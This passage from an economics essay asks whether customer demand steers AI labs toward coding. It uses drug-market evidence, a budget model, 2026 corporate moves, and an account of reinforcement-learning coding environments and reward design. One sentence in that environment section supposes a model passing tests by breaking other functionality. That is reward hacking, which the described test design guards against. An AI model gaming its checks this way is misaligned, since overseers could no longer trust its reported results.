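where π<sub>j</sub> is the profit from owning the best drug (which rises in proportion to the market), δ<sub>j</sub> is how productive research is in that line and *r* is the interest rate. A large market can make up for difficult science. If the market is too small, though, no firm does any research on it at all. Michael Kremer has made a similar point about malaria, which attracts too little research because the people who suffer from it can't pay much.

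Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014). They had sales data from 14 countries for 1997–2007 and counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient is new. Because new drugs can themselves raise a market's revenue, they predicted revenue from population, deaths from the relevant diseases and national income, then measured how innovation responded to the predicted revenue. The average elasticity was 0.23, so a market 10% larger would bring 2.3% more new drugs, or one more drug for every $2.5 billion of extra lifetime revenue. The $2.5 billion figure is plausible if a drug costs $800 million to $1 billion to develop and about half of its revenue goes on making and selling it. The estimated elasticity depends on the method, and fell to about 0.10 when the team assumed it was the same for every disease.

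Dubois and colleagues suggest several reasons why research might grow more slowly than the market. Rival drugs push prices down, competing teams duplicate each other's work, and researchers may use up the easier discoveries. They contrast their estimate with Acemoglu and Linn's figure of 4, but the figure of about 1 for actual spending is a fairer comparison, and it is still about four times their estimate.

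The measured effect of market size also depends on what is counted. Blume-Kohout and Sood found that after Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began to subsidise prescription drugs, a market 1% larger brought 2.8% more early clinical trials. Most candidate drugs fail in trials, and Dubois and colleagues point out that research effort could respond much more strongly to demand than useful results do. Likewise, an AI lab could move a lot of training into code and get only a modest improvement.

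These studies answer Mowery and Rosenberg's complaint about vague definitions, because the ageing of the baby-boom generation is a measurable shift in demand that drug companies did not cause. They don't show that demand is enough on its own to produce inventions, or that it has the same effect in every industry. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, examined 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 and found no support for the idea that growing demand drives innovation, though advances in the industries that supplied their technology did lead to more patents. The drug studies are better evidence on cause and effect, because Hötte measured demand by the growth of markets and customer industries, without an outside cause as clear as ageing. But medicine may be an unusually favourable case, because a drug company can aim its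 research at a particular disease. AI labs can also direct their research, by choosing which tasks to train on.

### A lab dividing its budget

A small model shows what this could mean for a lab. The lab has a training budget *B* to divide among several skills. It spends *x*<sub>i</sub> on skill *i*, whose market has size *M*<sub>i</sub>, and chooses the amounts to maximise

$$\sum_i M_i\, x_i^{a} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = B, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

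The number *a* determines how quickly the returns to training diminish. If *a* is 0.5, four times as much training produces twice as much skill.

At the best division, the last dollar must earn the same on every skill, since otherwise the lab would gain by moving it. The value of one more unit of training on skill *i* is *aM*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub><sup>a−1</sup>. Setting this equal to the same number λ for every skill gives

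$$x_i = \left(\frac{a M_i}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1-a)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_i \propto M_i^{1/(1-a)}$$

With *a* = 0.5, the exponent is 2. Suppose there are only two skills, coding with a market of 2 and another with a market of 1. Coding then receives four times as much training as the other skill, or 80 units out of a budget of 100. With this split, an extra unit of training is worth about 0.112 on either skill. If the lab had divided the budget in proportion to the markets, 67 to 33, an extra unit would still be worth more on coding.

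The size of the budget, *B*, doesn't affect the shares, so coding revenue that only enlarged *B* would have a funding effect but no steering effect. The steering effect occurs when the market for coding grows relative to other markets.

To connect the model to the evidence, we can treat the number of inventions as the equivalent of skill. In the model, the elasticity of skill with respect to the market is *a*/(1 − *a*), so each published estimate implies a value of *a*. For a coding market twice the size of the other:

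| Estimate | Elasticity | Implied *a* | Coding's budget relative to the other's | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, new drugs | 0.23 | 0.19 | 2.3 times | 70% |
| Scherer, equipment patents | 0.69 | 0.41 | 3.2 times | 76% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, new drugs, actual spending | about 1 | 0.5 | 4 times | 80% |

These percentages are unsuitable for predicting what a real lab does, because they are based on other industries and leave out competition. But even with the weakest response in the table, the larger market gets more than 67% of the budget, which would be its proportional share.

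The lab wouldn't lose much by getting the division wrong, though. With *a* = 0.5, ignoring the market and splitting the budget equally would reduce the total value by only about 5%. Managers who had other reasons to favour some skill could therefore do so with little loss, at least if customers didn't leave for a rival with a slightly better model.

### When the lab is its own customer

AI labs also write software, so a model that codes well is useful to them even if they never sell it. Let *V* be the value of coding skill to the lab itself. The lab acts as though the market for coding were *M* + *V*. If coding and the other skill each have a market of 1, and *V* is also 1, coding is worth twice as much to the lab as the other skill and again receives 80% of the budget.

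Three imaginary labs could therefore have identical budgets for completely different reasons:

| | Coding customers (*M*) | Own use (*V*) | Other skill's market | Coding's share | Share without coding customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 0% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Own use only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 80% | 80% |

We can't tell from a high coding share whether customers or the lab's own needs caused it. The last column would answer this, but nobody can directly observe what it describes. Ease of training could also produce a high share. If customers valued both skills equally and the lab had no use for either, but each unit of training produced twice as much value in coding because programs can check the answers, coding would still get 80%.

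Firms outside AI often invent for their own use. Of the equipment and process inventions that Scherer could trace to particular manufacturing industries, 75% were for use in the industry that produced them. Demand from other industries still affected invention, and investment predicted equipment patents slightly better when the inventions were for sale than when they were for internal use. An AI lab's own needs and its customers' spending can both affect what it invents.

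Separating the two motives requires a change in *M* that leaves *V* alone, as ageing did for medicines. Suppose a new law forced banks to rewrite old programs in COBOL, a 1950s language that AI researchers hardly ever use. If labs then trained their models more heavily on COBOL, customers would be the likely reason. If coding customers doubled their spending at each of the three labs in the table, coding's share would rise to 94% at the lab that trains only for customers and to 90% at the lab with both motives, but would stay at 80% at the lab that trains only for its own use.

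### Spillover between skills

The example so far assumes that training on one skill does nothing for the other. Suppose instead that there is some spillover, so that each unit spent on one skill also counts as half a unit of training on the other. An 80/20 split then has the effect of 90 units for coding and 60 for the other skill. With *a* = 0.5, coding skill ends up about 1.2 times as high as the other skill, compared with twice as high without spillover. If spillover were complete, both skills would benefit from all 100 units, and the split would not affect what the model could do.

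Spillover weakens steering in this sense, but it can make the budget look more steered. Once each unit spent on coding is worth at least a quarter of a unit spent on the other skill, the lab in this example should spend its whole budget on coding. With half a unit of spillover, coding skill would still be only about 1.4 times the other skill. The lab would also have less reason to pay attention to the market, because splitting the budget equally would reduce total value by about 4%, or by less than 1% if spillover were nine-tenths of a unit.

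In medicine, research on one disease sometimes helps with another. Viagra came from work on high blood pressure and angina, after researchers noticed its side effects in a clinical study. Ardea, a biotechnology company, discovered by accident that an AIDS drug it was developing might treat gout. But Dubois and colleagues believe such crossovers between broad classes of drugs are fairly rare, so we can reasonably think of drug companies as having a separate budget for each disease. An AI lab, by contrast, usually trains one model for many purposes, and practice at finding errors in code might also help the model find errors in a proof or a contract. If so, coding customers would also be paying for improvements in other skills, and they would have less influence over what the model is good at than the training budget suggests.

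### Where drugs and models differ

Labs can also respond to sales much faster than drug companies. They release new models within months, so this year's coding revenue can affect the next model's training, whereas a drug company has to guess what patients will need more than a decade from now. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, investing far ahead of a growing market is unprofitable because a rival will have overtaken the product by the time the customers arrive. Dubois and colleagues object that drugs share their markets with partial substitutes and seldom replace one another completely. The assumption of complete replacement may fit AI models somewhat better, since a leading model can lose its lead within months, although customers who have built their tools around a model don't all switch at once.

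The drug results are hard to apply to AI mainly because nothing like ageing created the market for coding assistants. Business spending on coding grew nearly eightfold in a year while the models and the agents built on them were improving rapidly, and the tools of 2022 could hardly have attracted that much spending. In the model's terms, *M* depends on earlier choices of *x*. A lab might begin training on code for its own use or because code is easy to check, find that customers will pay for the result, and then train on it even more. Customers would then have influenced only the later training, but revenue and the coding share would rise together whether or not customers had prompted the initial training.

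Drug research is also easier to observe than model training. The US Food and Drug Administration approves each new drug by name, so economists can count new drugs by disease. Model training has no such public record, and economists can't tell from a better coding score how much of the training budget went to code.

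## What AI labs did in response to the coding market

AI labs don't disclose how they divide their training budgets, but the products they close and the companies they buy are public. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and SpaceX each made a large move towards coding. Anthropic had concentrated on coding earlier, and it has said more about its reasons than the other three.

### OpenAI closes Sora

OpenAI launched an app for Sora, its video-generating model, in September 2025, and the app went viral. On 24 March 2026 the company announced that it would shut the app down and leave video generation out of ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI changed its plans for shopping in ChatGPT, moving away from handling purchases but still helping people browse products. OpenAI also halted an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that month, according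 to *Why Sora failed*, an analysis by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, had given employees the reason a week earlier, telling them that the company was "orienting aggressively" towards high-productivity uses and pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app* cites reports that OpenAI wanted to refocus the whole company on competing with Anthropic, whose models were spreading quickly among businesses and software developers. SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise describes OpenAI as trying to repeat Anthropic's success and directing more of its scarce computing power to productivity tools.

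OpenAI gave up a major deal with Disney when it discontinued the Sora app. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Disney had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI before the two companies ended the partnership.

In return, OpenAI got back the chips that Sora had used, though estimates of how many vary widely. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day. Sacra estimates that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on video, at about $1.30 and 40 minutes of chip time per ten-second clip. At that price, $15 million would pay for about 11.5 million clips a day. Sora's daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell to less than half that, so even at the peak, each user would have had to make more than 11 clips a day, over twice the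 app's free allowance of about five.

The smaller figure, $1 million a day, is therefore more believable for the months before the closure, although it is a loss, so the full cost must have been higher. At Sacra's cost per clip, that amount would pay for about 21,000 chips running around the clock, while Sacra's own total would pay for about 320,000. Closing Sora probably gave OpenAI useful extra capacity, but not enough to transform its coding business.

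Before OpenAI announced Sora's closure, it reportedly moved Sora's processing resources to running a new model, code-named Spud, that powers coding and business products. Running a model means answering customers' requests, so this move alone wouldn't increase coding's share of training. Suppose a lab uses 60,000 chips to serve customers and 40,000 to train models, with 12,000 of the training chips working on code. If it closes a video app and uses the app's 10,000 serving chips to run a coding agent, coding takes up much more of the lab's hardware, but its share of training is still 30%.

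Not everyone who built Sora moved to coding research. SiliconANGLE reported that the team would turn to longer-term and potentially more profitable projects. According to The Decoder, Sora continues as research on world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings behave, with the eventual aim of "automating the physical economy".

OpenAI's change of direction may also be less permanent than it looked in March. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company intended to bring the model back. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had continued to work on video in the meantime. If OpenAI does revive Sora, the closure will look partly like a way to ration chips during a shortage, with coding given priority. OpenAI was still pursuing consumers in March, when it was testing advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT.

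Still, Simo's instruction is among the best public evidence for the steering effect. OpenAI paused existing projects in favor of coding, which growth alone would not have required, and gave customers as the reason. The instruction is strong evidence that the effect shaped OpenAI's products and its use of computing power, but weaker evidence that it shaped training.

### Google sets up a coding team

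In April 2026 The Information reported that Google was forming a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to build better coding models. Some of Google DeepMind's engineers had concluded that the latest models in Claude Code were better than the comparable versions of Gemini, Google's model. Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), which summarises the report, names Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously led pretraining at DeepMind, as the team's leader. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, and Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, were also involved.

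In a leaked memo, Brin told staff that to win "the final sprint" Google had to "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution and turn our models into primary developers". Agentic execution means carrying out a long task step by step, and a primary developer would be a model that writes most of the code. Brin doesn't mention customers in the published passage. "The final sprint" seems to refer to a race between labs to build much more capable AI, though it could mean other things.

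Google intended to build some of the new models for its own employees and to train them on its private code. It reportedly can't release models trained this way, presumably because they could reveal parts of that code to outsiders. Google would earn nothing directly from coding customers on such a model, so the benefit to its own work has to justify the cost. In this part of its training, Google resembles the imaginary lab that trains on code only for its own use.

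Google may have built the models for reasons other than speeding up AI research. Most of its code presumably runs products such as search, maps and email, and a model that knows this code well would help thousands of engineers who don't work on AI. A company spokesperson told The Information that the use of coding tools had been "turbocharging our model and AI tooling development". So AI research benefited too, but the statement doesn't establish that speeding it up was the reason for the plan.

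Google also pushed its employees to use the tools it already had. It tracked who used Jetski, its internal coding tool, held mandatory training sessions and required people to use AI for certain tasks. In February Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, had said that AI wrote about half of the company's code, while Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said early in 2026 that it wrote nearly all of Anthropic's. The spokesperson described "tremendous adoption", which is less impressive given that Google tracked and sometimes required use.

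Google did not announce that it was closing anything to make room for the team. The team took up valuable time from very senior researchers, but that loss is hard to measure from outside. A company with Google's income can often add a project without cutting another. If Google did so here, the share of training that went to code may have risen only a little.

Google's work on coding is hard to explain by customer demand alone. By Menlo's estimate, Google's share of business spending on model access had dropped to 9% in 2026, so it had less coding revenue to protect than Anthropic or OpenAI. It pursued coding anyway, partly with models that it could not sell. But the commercial market influenced the timing, because Google's engineers were comparing Gemini with a product that Anthropic had built for paying customers. Even a lab that cared only about automating its own research could learn from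 a rival's product that coding agents had become good enough to be worth building.

### SpaceX buys Cursor

In June 2026, SpaceX, which also trains AI models, announced that it would buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock. Anysphere makes Cursor, a coding product that already had customers. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, reported on 15 August that the purchase was complete. Because SpaceX paid in stock, it did not have to take the money out of its training budget, but its existing shareholders ended up owning a smaller part of the company.

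The simplest benefit of owning an editor is keeping money that would otherwise go to another lab. If Cursor passed on 70% of its revenue, as in the earlier example, it would pay other labs $2.8 billion a year at a run rate of $4 billion. If SpaceX could serve all of Cursor's customers with its own models, it would keep the $2.8 billion, less the cost of running them. In practice, it can keep that money only to the extent that programmers accept its models. Someone who subscribes to Cursor to use Claude may well leave if Cursor stops offering it.

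A lab whose coding model is slightly behind has trouble persuading programmers to try it, because changing tools takes effort. If the lab owns a code editor, it can make its model the default, so the editor's users can try it without switching tools. The lab also sees how programmers respond to the model's work, which can help with training.

Cursor, a large customer of Anthropic and OpenAI, is now part of a competitor. The two labs can continue selling it models, which helps a rival keep its users, or stop and lose the revenue.

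These benefits would have to grow a great deal to justify the $60 billion price. At a run rate of $4 billion a year, SpaceX would need 15 years to earn it back, even with no costs. SpaceX must have expected Cursor to become much larger, or have valued it for something besides its current sales. Better models for its own engineers could be part of that, but a company can get those by training or renting a model, without buying a business with millions of subscribers. A wish for customers and a stronger position against rival labs explains the purchase much better than a wish to automate research does.

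The share of Cursor's work that runs on SpaceX's own models a year from now would be a good test of whether buying Cursor steered SpaceX's training towards code. If the share is high and customers have stayed, SpaceX will have had to train models that programmers like. If most users still choose Claude or GPT models, SpaceX will mainly have bought a product that sells access to its competitors' models.

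### Anthropic's early bet

Anthropic has no equivalent of the Sora closure, because it chose coding before it had built a large consumer business that it might have to cut. The products it gave up are harder to see because it never built them and so had no closure to announce.

Sholto Douglas's explanation that coding both helps Anthropic's research and pays for it has nearly become official company doctrine. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 employees wrote code by hand. From 2023 to 2025 they copied short pieces of code out of chatbots. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and now agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. In a possible next stage, called "closing the loop", agents would become able to build and train models, so Claude could continually improve later versions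 of itself.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as saying that closing the loop is also the core of Anthropic's business plan. This connects all three motives, because Anthropic wants to automate research to stay ahead of other labs, and it needs to stay ahead to keep its paying customers.

Anthropic also needs revenue from customers to carry out the plan. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money in hand at $131 billion. Even at October's run rate of about $81 billion, it would need more than eight years of revenue, with no other expenses, to cover the difference. Automating research on that scale depends on revenue growing much further. Businesses that want coding help have been the main source of growth so far, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

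Anthropic added to its warnings when it amended the filing on 2 November. IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the new passages. Anthropic wrote that it had once been slow to notice a large acceleration in its research, and that this could happen again. It also said that it might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven progress, based on internal estimates and expectations for its next models. In a further amendment on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, again based on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

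Anthropic wrote that it does not intend to let Claude design and train leading models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. So "closing the loop" in the business plan may stop short of full autonomy, with people still approving what the agents do.

Anthropic's employees use what the company sells. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its code base, and LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) cites the October filing for a figure of 90% for Claude's own code. An example in *When AI builds itself* shows why the company's needs are hard to separate from its customers'. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the fault to a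 single obscure debugging setting. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. The failing jobs were part of AI research, but a bank whose payment servers kept crashing would want the same skill.

The timing makes the research motive harder to confirm. Before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code that Anthropic added, and the amount of code each engineer produced had not changed since 2021. Anthropic's models were therefore giving its own engineers little measurable help when it first chose to concentrate on coding. If automating research was a reason for that choice, Anthropic was betting on what later models could do. Coding revenue was also partly a bet, since the whole company earned only $386 million in 2024.

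People also tend to remember decisions that turned out well as more deliberate than they were. Anthropic published its fullest explanations in 2026, after coding had made it one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and it wrote each for a particular audience. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes how the company released *When AI builds itself* alongside an effort to prepare lawmakers for the idea of self-improving AI. The filing was meant for investors, and IT之家 notes the sceptics' objection that such documents advertise a company as well as disclose its risks. But investors can sue a company over a misleading filing, so Anthropic had good reason not to invent a business plan.

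Anthropic's leaders seem to believe that AI may soon build its own successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A manager who believes this has a strong reason to train models on code regardless of what customers want, and the forecast can influence the budget even if it is wrong. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many outsiders are less convinced, because today's coding agents still rely on human engineers to organise, direct and judge the work, which they see as far from self-improving AI. The same article quotes OpenAI as also seeing "early signs" of self-improvement in current systems, so Anthropic is not the only lab with this motive.

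### How the motives mix

The four companies' reasons fall into three groups: revenue from customers, competition with other labs and the automation of AI research. Anthropic gives all three, and none of the other three companies fits neatly into one group.

| | What changed | What it gave up | Customers' money | Rivalry | Automating research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed Sora and focused on coding and business users, March 2026 | Video app, Disney partnership, handling purchases | Stated | Widely reported | Not given as a reason for the change |
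| Google | Set up a coding team, April 2026 | Senior researchers' time | Minor in the published reasons | Stated in Brin's memo | Suggested by the plan for internal models |
| SpaceX | Bought Cursor, completed August 2026 | $60 billion in stock | Likely from the purchase itself | Likely from the purchase itself | Little sign of it |
| Anthropic | Concentrated on coding before 2025 | Other products it might have built | Stated | Stated | Stated |

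Rivalry is the hardest of the three to interpret, because labs compete for two different things. OpenAI wanted to win business customers from Anthropic, and it would have no reason to compete for them if they stopped paying for coding help. Brin's "final sprint" sounds more like a contest to build the most capable AI first, which would continue without those customers. When a lab says it has to catch up in coding, we need to know what it fears losing before we can count the statement as evidence about customers.

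The two contests also reinforce each other. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared badly with OpenAI's in practical use. If he is right, a lab that falls behind in model quality soon loses revenue and then has less to spend on catching up. A manager in that position would train harder on code both to win customers and to keep up in the race, and might not be able to say which reason mattered more.

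The timing suggests that the market played some role. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all acted after Claude Code had become a commercial success. OpenAI and Google had been building coding models for years and presumably had always wanted to automate some of their own work, but they reorganised only when a competitor was winning customers. Better technology could explain part of this, because agents became far more useful during 2025 and every lab could see it. But better agents would not explain why OpenAI's managers talked to their staff about business users.

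### What outsiders can measure

No lab publishes the share of its training that goes to code, so outsiders have to use indirect measures, each of which captures something slightly different.

Estimates of computing power come closest to describing a lab's whole budget. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending on computing among serving customers, running experiments and training the models it released. The estimate breaks spending down by stage of work, but not by skill. An experiment on making training more stable may help equally with code, translation and medical questions, so assigning its cost to any one of them would be arbitrary.

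Staffing is easier to observe because job changes are public and journalists report them. Google's choice of Borgeaud, a former head of pretraining, suggests that it wanted to change how it trains its models, not only the product around them. But headcount is a poor guide to spending, because a small team can use more chips than a large one.

The $60 billion that SpaceX paid for Cursor covers its customers, brand and staff as well as anything that might improve SpaceX's models. Adding that amount to an estimate of what labs spend on training for code would seriously overstate their spending.

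AI wrote about half of Google's code in February and over 80% of Anthropic's in May. These shares measure how much employees use the models, but they also depend on what each company counts. Anthropic counted code merged into its shared code base, while Google may have used another definition. A high share makes it more credible that a lab needs coding skill for its own work, but the lab could reach that share with a model trained mainly for customers.

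Spending on training environments should be more revealing, because each environment teaches a particular kind of task. If a lab bought far more environments for repairing business software than for running machine-learning experiments, customer demand would be the more likely reason. But labs also build their own environments, which may differ from the ones they buy.

A lab could settle much of this without revealing how its models work. For each new model, it would only have to publish roughly what percentage of the reinforcement learning went to software tasks, and how much of that was for work that customers do but AI researchers don't. Comparing those percentages with the previous year's coding revenue would show whether training had shifted towards code, by how much and when, though it wouldn't prove that revenue caused the shift.

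## How models are trained to code and what paying users add

AI labs say little about how much they train on code, but they and their suppliers have described how the training works. Some of the most detailed accounts come from Cursor, which began training its own models while still selling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Customers' payments fund practice tasks and computing power, and their use of the product shows the company what its models should practise and which answers programmers keep.

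### One bug and eight attempts

A training environment for code often starts from a real project. Suppose the maintainers of a hotel-booking program fixed a bug that charged some guests twice. The environment's builder copies the project's repository (its files and their history) as it stood just before the fix, and removes the later history so that the model can't look up the answer. The builder then writes a short description of the bug and sets aside two kinds of test. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, so that the model can't succeed by breaking refunds to stop the double charges.

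The model gets its own copy of the project on an isolated virtual computer, with tools for editing files, running commands and searching the code. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that manages hundreds of thousands of these computers in each cluster and can start more than 500 a second. Cursor gives the model nearly the same tools as its customers' agents use, so that what it learns in training carries over to the product.

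The model then makes eight separate attempts, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random, and a program runs the hidden tests on the files that each attempt leaves behind. If two attempts pass, they again score 0.75 above the group's average and the other six 0.25 below it. Researchers call these differences advantages. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, the training procedure moves the model's internal numbers, θ, in the direction

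$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here *A*<sub>i</sub> is the advantage of attempt *y*<sub>i</sub>, and the term after it is the change in θ that would make that attempt more probable. A negative advantage reverses the change.

To see what this does, suppose the eight attempts differed only in their first step, and that the model chose each of two first steps half the time:

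| First step | Attempts | Passed | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payment log | 4 | 2 | 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1 |
| Edit the code at once | 4 | 0 | −4 × 0.25 = −1 |

If a single internal number controls this choice and the procedure takes a step of size 1, the chance of reading the log first rises from 50% to about 53%. Two of the attempts in which the model read the log failed, but those attempts still did better on average than the others, so the chance rose without anyone telling the model that logs are useful. A training run repeats this over a great many tasks, and Cursor's runs never use the same task twice.

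Many versions of this method also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Cursor omits this step. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but four of them lose 0.02 for using too many tokens. The advantages are then +0.01 and −0.01, which suit such a small difference. Dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.01, would turn them into +1 and −1. In the double-charging example, the same division gives a failing attempt only −0.58, so the model would be penalized more for using slightly too many tokens than for failing to fix the bug.

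A single score for a whole attempt also reveals little about individual mistakes, because an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the mistake hardly affects the final score. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor addresses this by inserting a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and seeing how the hint changes the model's choice of tokens. Cursor then trains the model to make the improved choice without the hint.

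Reinforcement learning apparently enabled Cursor's Composer 2 to solve tasks that it could not have solved before in the same number of tries. Critics argue that such training mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. If so, the model's average score should rise during training, while the number of tasks it solves at least once in several tries should stay flat. Cursor found that both rose. Composer 2 started from a large model that had already learned a lot of code, though, so the result may not hold for weaker models.

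### What the money buys

In early 2026 Chris Barber and JS Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups about this market, for a newsletter published by Epoch AI. Barber and Denain collected these prices, some of them from other published reports:

| What a lab buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website for practice | About $20,000 |
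| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract for one quarter | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

Coding environments are cheaper to set up than an imitation of Slack, because a builder can copy a repository but has to construct the imitation. Most of the expense in a coding environment is the task itself, including the expert's time and the checks on the expert's work. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing the experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. A researcher at another company worried about contractors who hand the job to a language model. Engineers who can build good environments are also expensive. Mechanize, a start-up that makes coding environments and reportedly works with Anthropic, has offered salaries of up to $500,000, according to Dataconomy.

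A lab that pays extra for exclusive use of a task gets the same task it would get at the ordinary price. The extra money only keeps rivals from using the task, so labs that pay it must believe that particular tasks can give them an advantage.

Computing power can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. That comes to $7.50 an attempt and $480 for one training run. If the lab uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400, and saving a few hundred dollars on a poor task looks foolish. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, which depends heavily on the assumptions:

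| Attempts per run | Cost per attempt | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | $7.50 | $480 | $2,400 |
| 64 | $2.50 | $160 | $800 |
| 8 | $7.50 | $60 | $300 |
| 8 | $2.50 | $20 | $100 |

The lower cost per attempt is plausible because $15 is roughly what a customer would pay, and a lab running its own model pays less. In the bottom row, computing costs less than the cheapest task in Barber and Denain's range. Long attempts raise the computing cost, however. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a model that Cursor trained with SpaceX's AI division. It gives an average cost of $10.19 per task on Cursor's own benchmark at the highest effort setting. At that price, 64 attempts would cost about $650. Cursor also made the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.7 longer than for the previous version and weighted it towards problems that take many hours.

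Labs need many attempts at hard tasks because the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If the model fixes a bug 3% of the time, all the attempts will fail in 78% of groups of eight, but in only 14% of groups of 64. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that they wanted tasks the model could solve at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. As models improve, today's tasks become too easy and labs have to buy or build harder ones.

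The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200–$2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if it were spent on nothing else. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's projected spending of around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Computing is the much larger expense even for a smaller company like Anthropic. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that the labs are intent on increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning. Coding revenue therefore helps mainly by paying for chips, which can be used to train a model on anything. What the model learns depends on the choice of tasks, which cost much less.

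Tasks may have become cheaper since Barber and Denain's interviews, because models now help make them. A coding agent good enough to sell can therefore help produce training tasks for its successor. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified problems and how to verify solutions, and large groups of agents built and tested the environments. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

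### Which tasks labs ask for

Environments for mathematics and coding came first and are still the most common. Demand for mathematics environments may be shrinking, partly because mathematical skill doesn't carry over as well to other work. Coding remains a major source of demand, and the tasks increasingly resemble a programmer's job, with issue trackers and code editors as well as a failing test. Barber and Denain also found significant growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

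One founder said that labs care a great deal about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". By that account, labs consider both market demand and ease of checking when they buy training tasks. How much of coding's lead comes from ease of checking alone is a separate question. When labs buy tasks such as filing expense reports, they are probably thinking of customers, because AI researchers have little need for a model that can do this.

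This evidence is thin, however. Nobody has published what labs spend on coding environments as a share of the total, and the founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed profit from the impression that demand is booming. Purchases are also an unrepresentative sample of what labs train on. Labs build some environments themselves to avoid suppliers' profit margins, to keep their priorities secret, and because they know some subjects, such as AI research, better than any supplier. A lab could buy thousands of tasks in business software and build its machine-learning tasks in-house, and its suppliers would see only the tasks inspired by customers.

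### What users add

A product gives its maker something that no supplier sells, which is a record of how people respond to the model's work. Cursor has trained on these responses since before it had a coding agent of its own. Its completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit, and by September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects and 0 for showing nothing. (These happen to be the same numbers as in the double-charging example, but here Cursor chose them.) If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

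$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Making a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor could set any other threshold *t* by using a reward of 1 − *t* for an accepted suggestion and −*t* for a rejected one. Its actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore. This made the product better, but most of the gain came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

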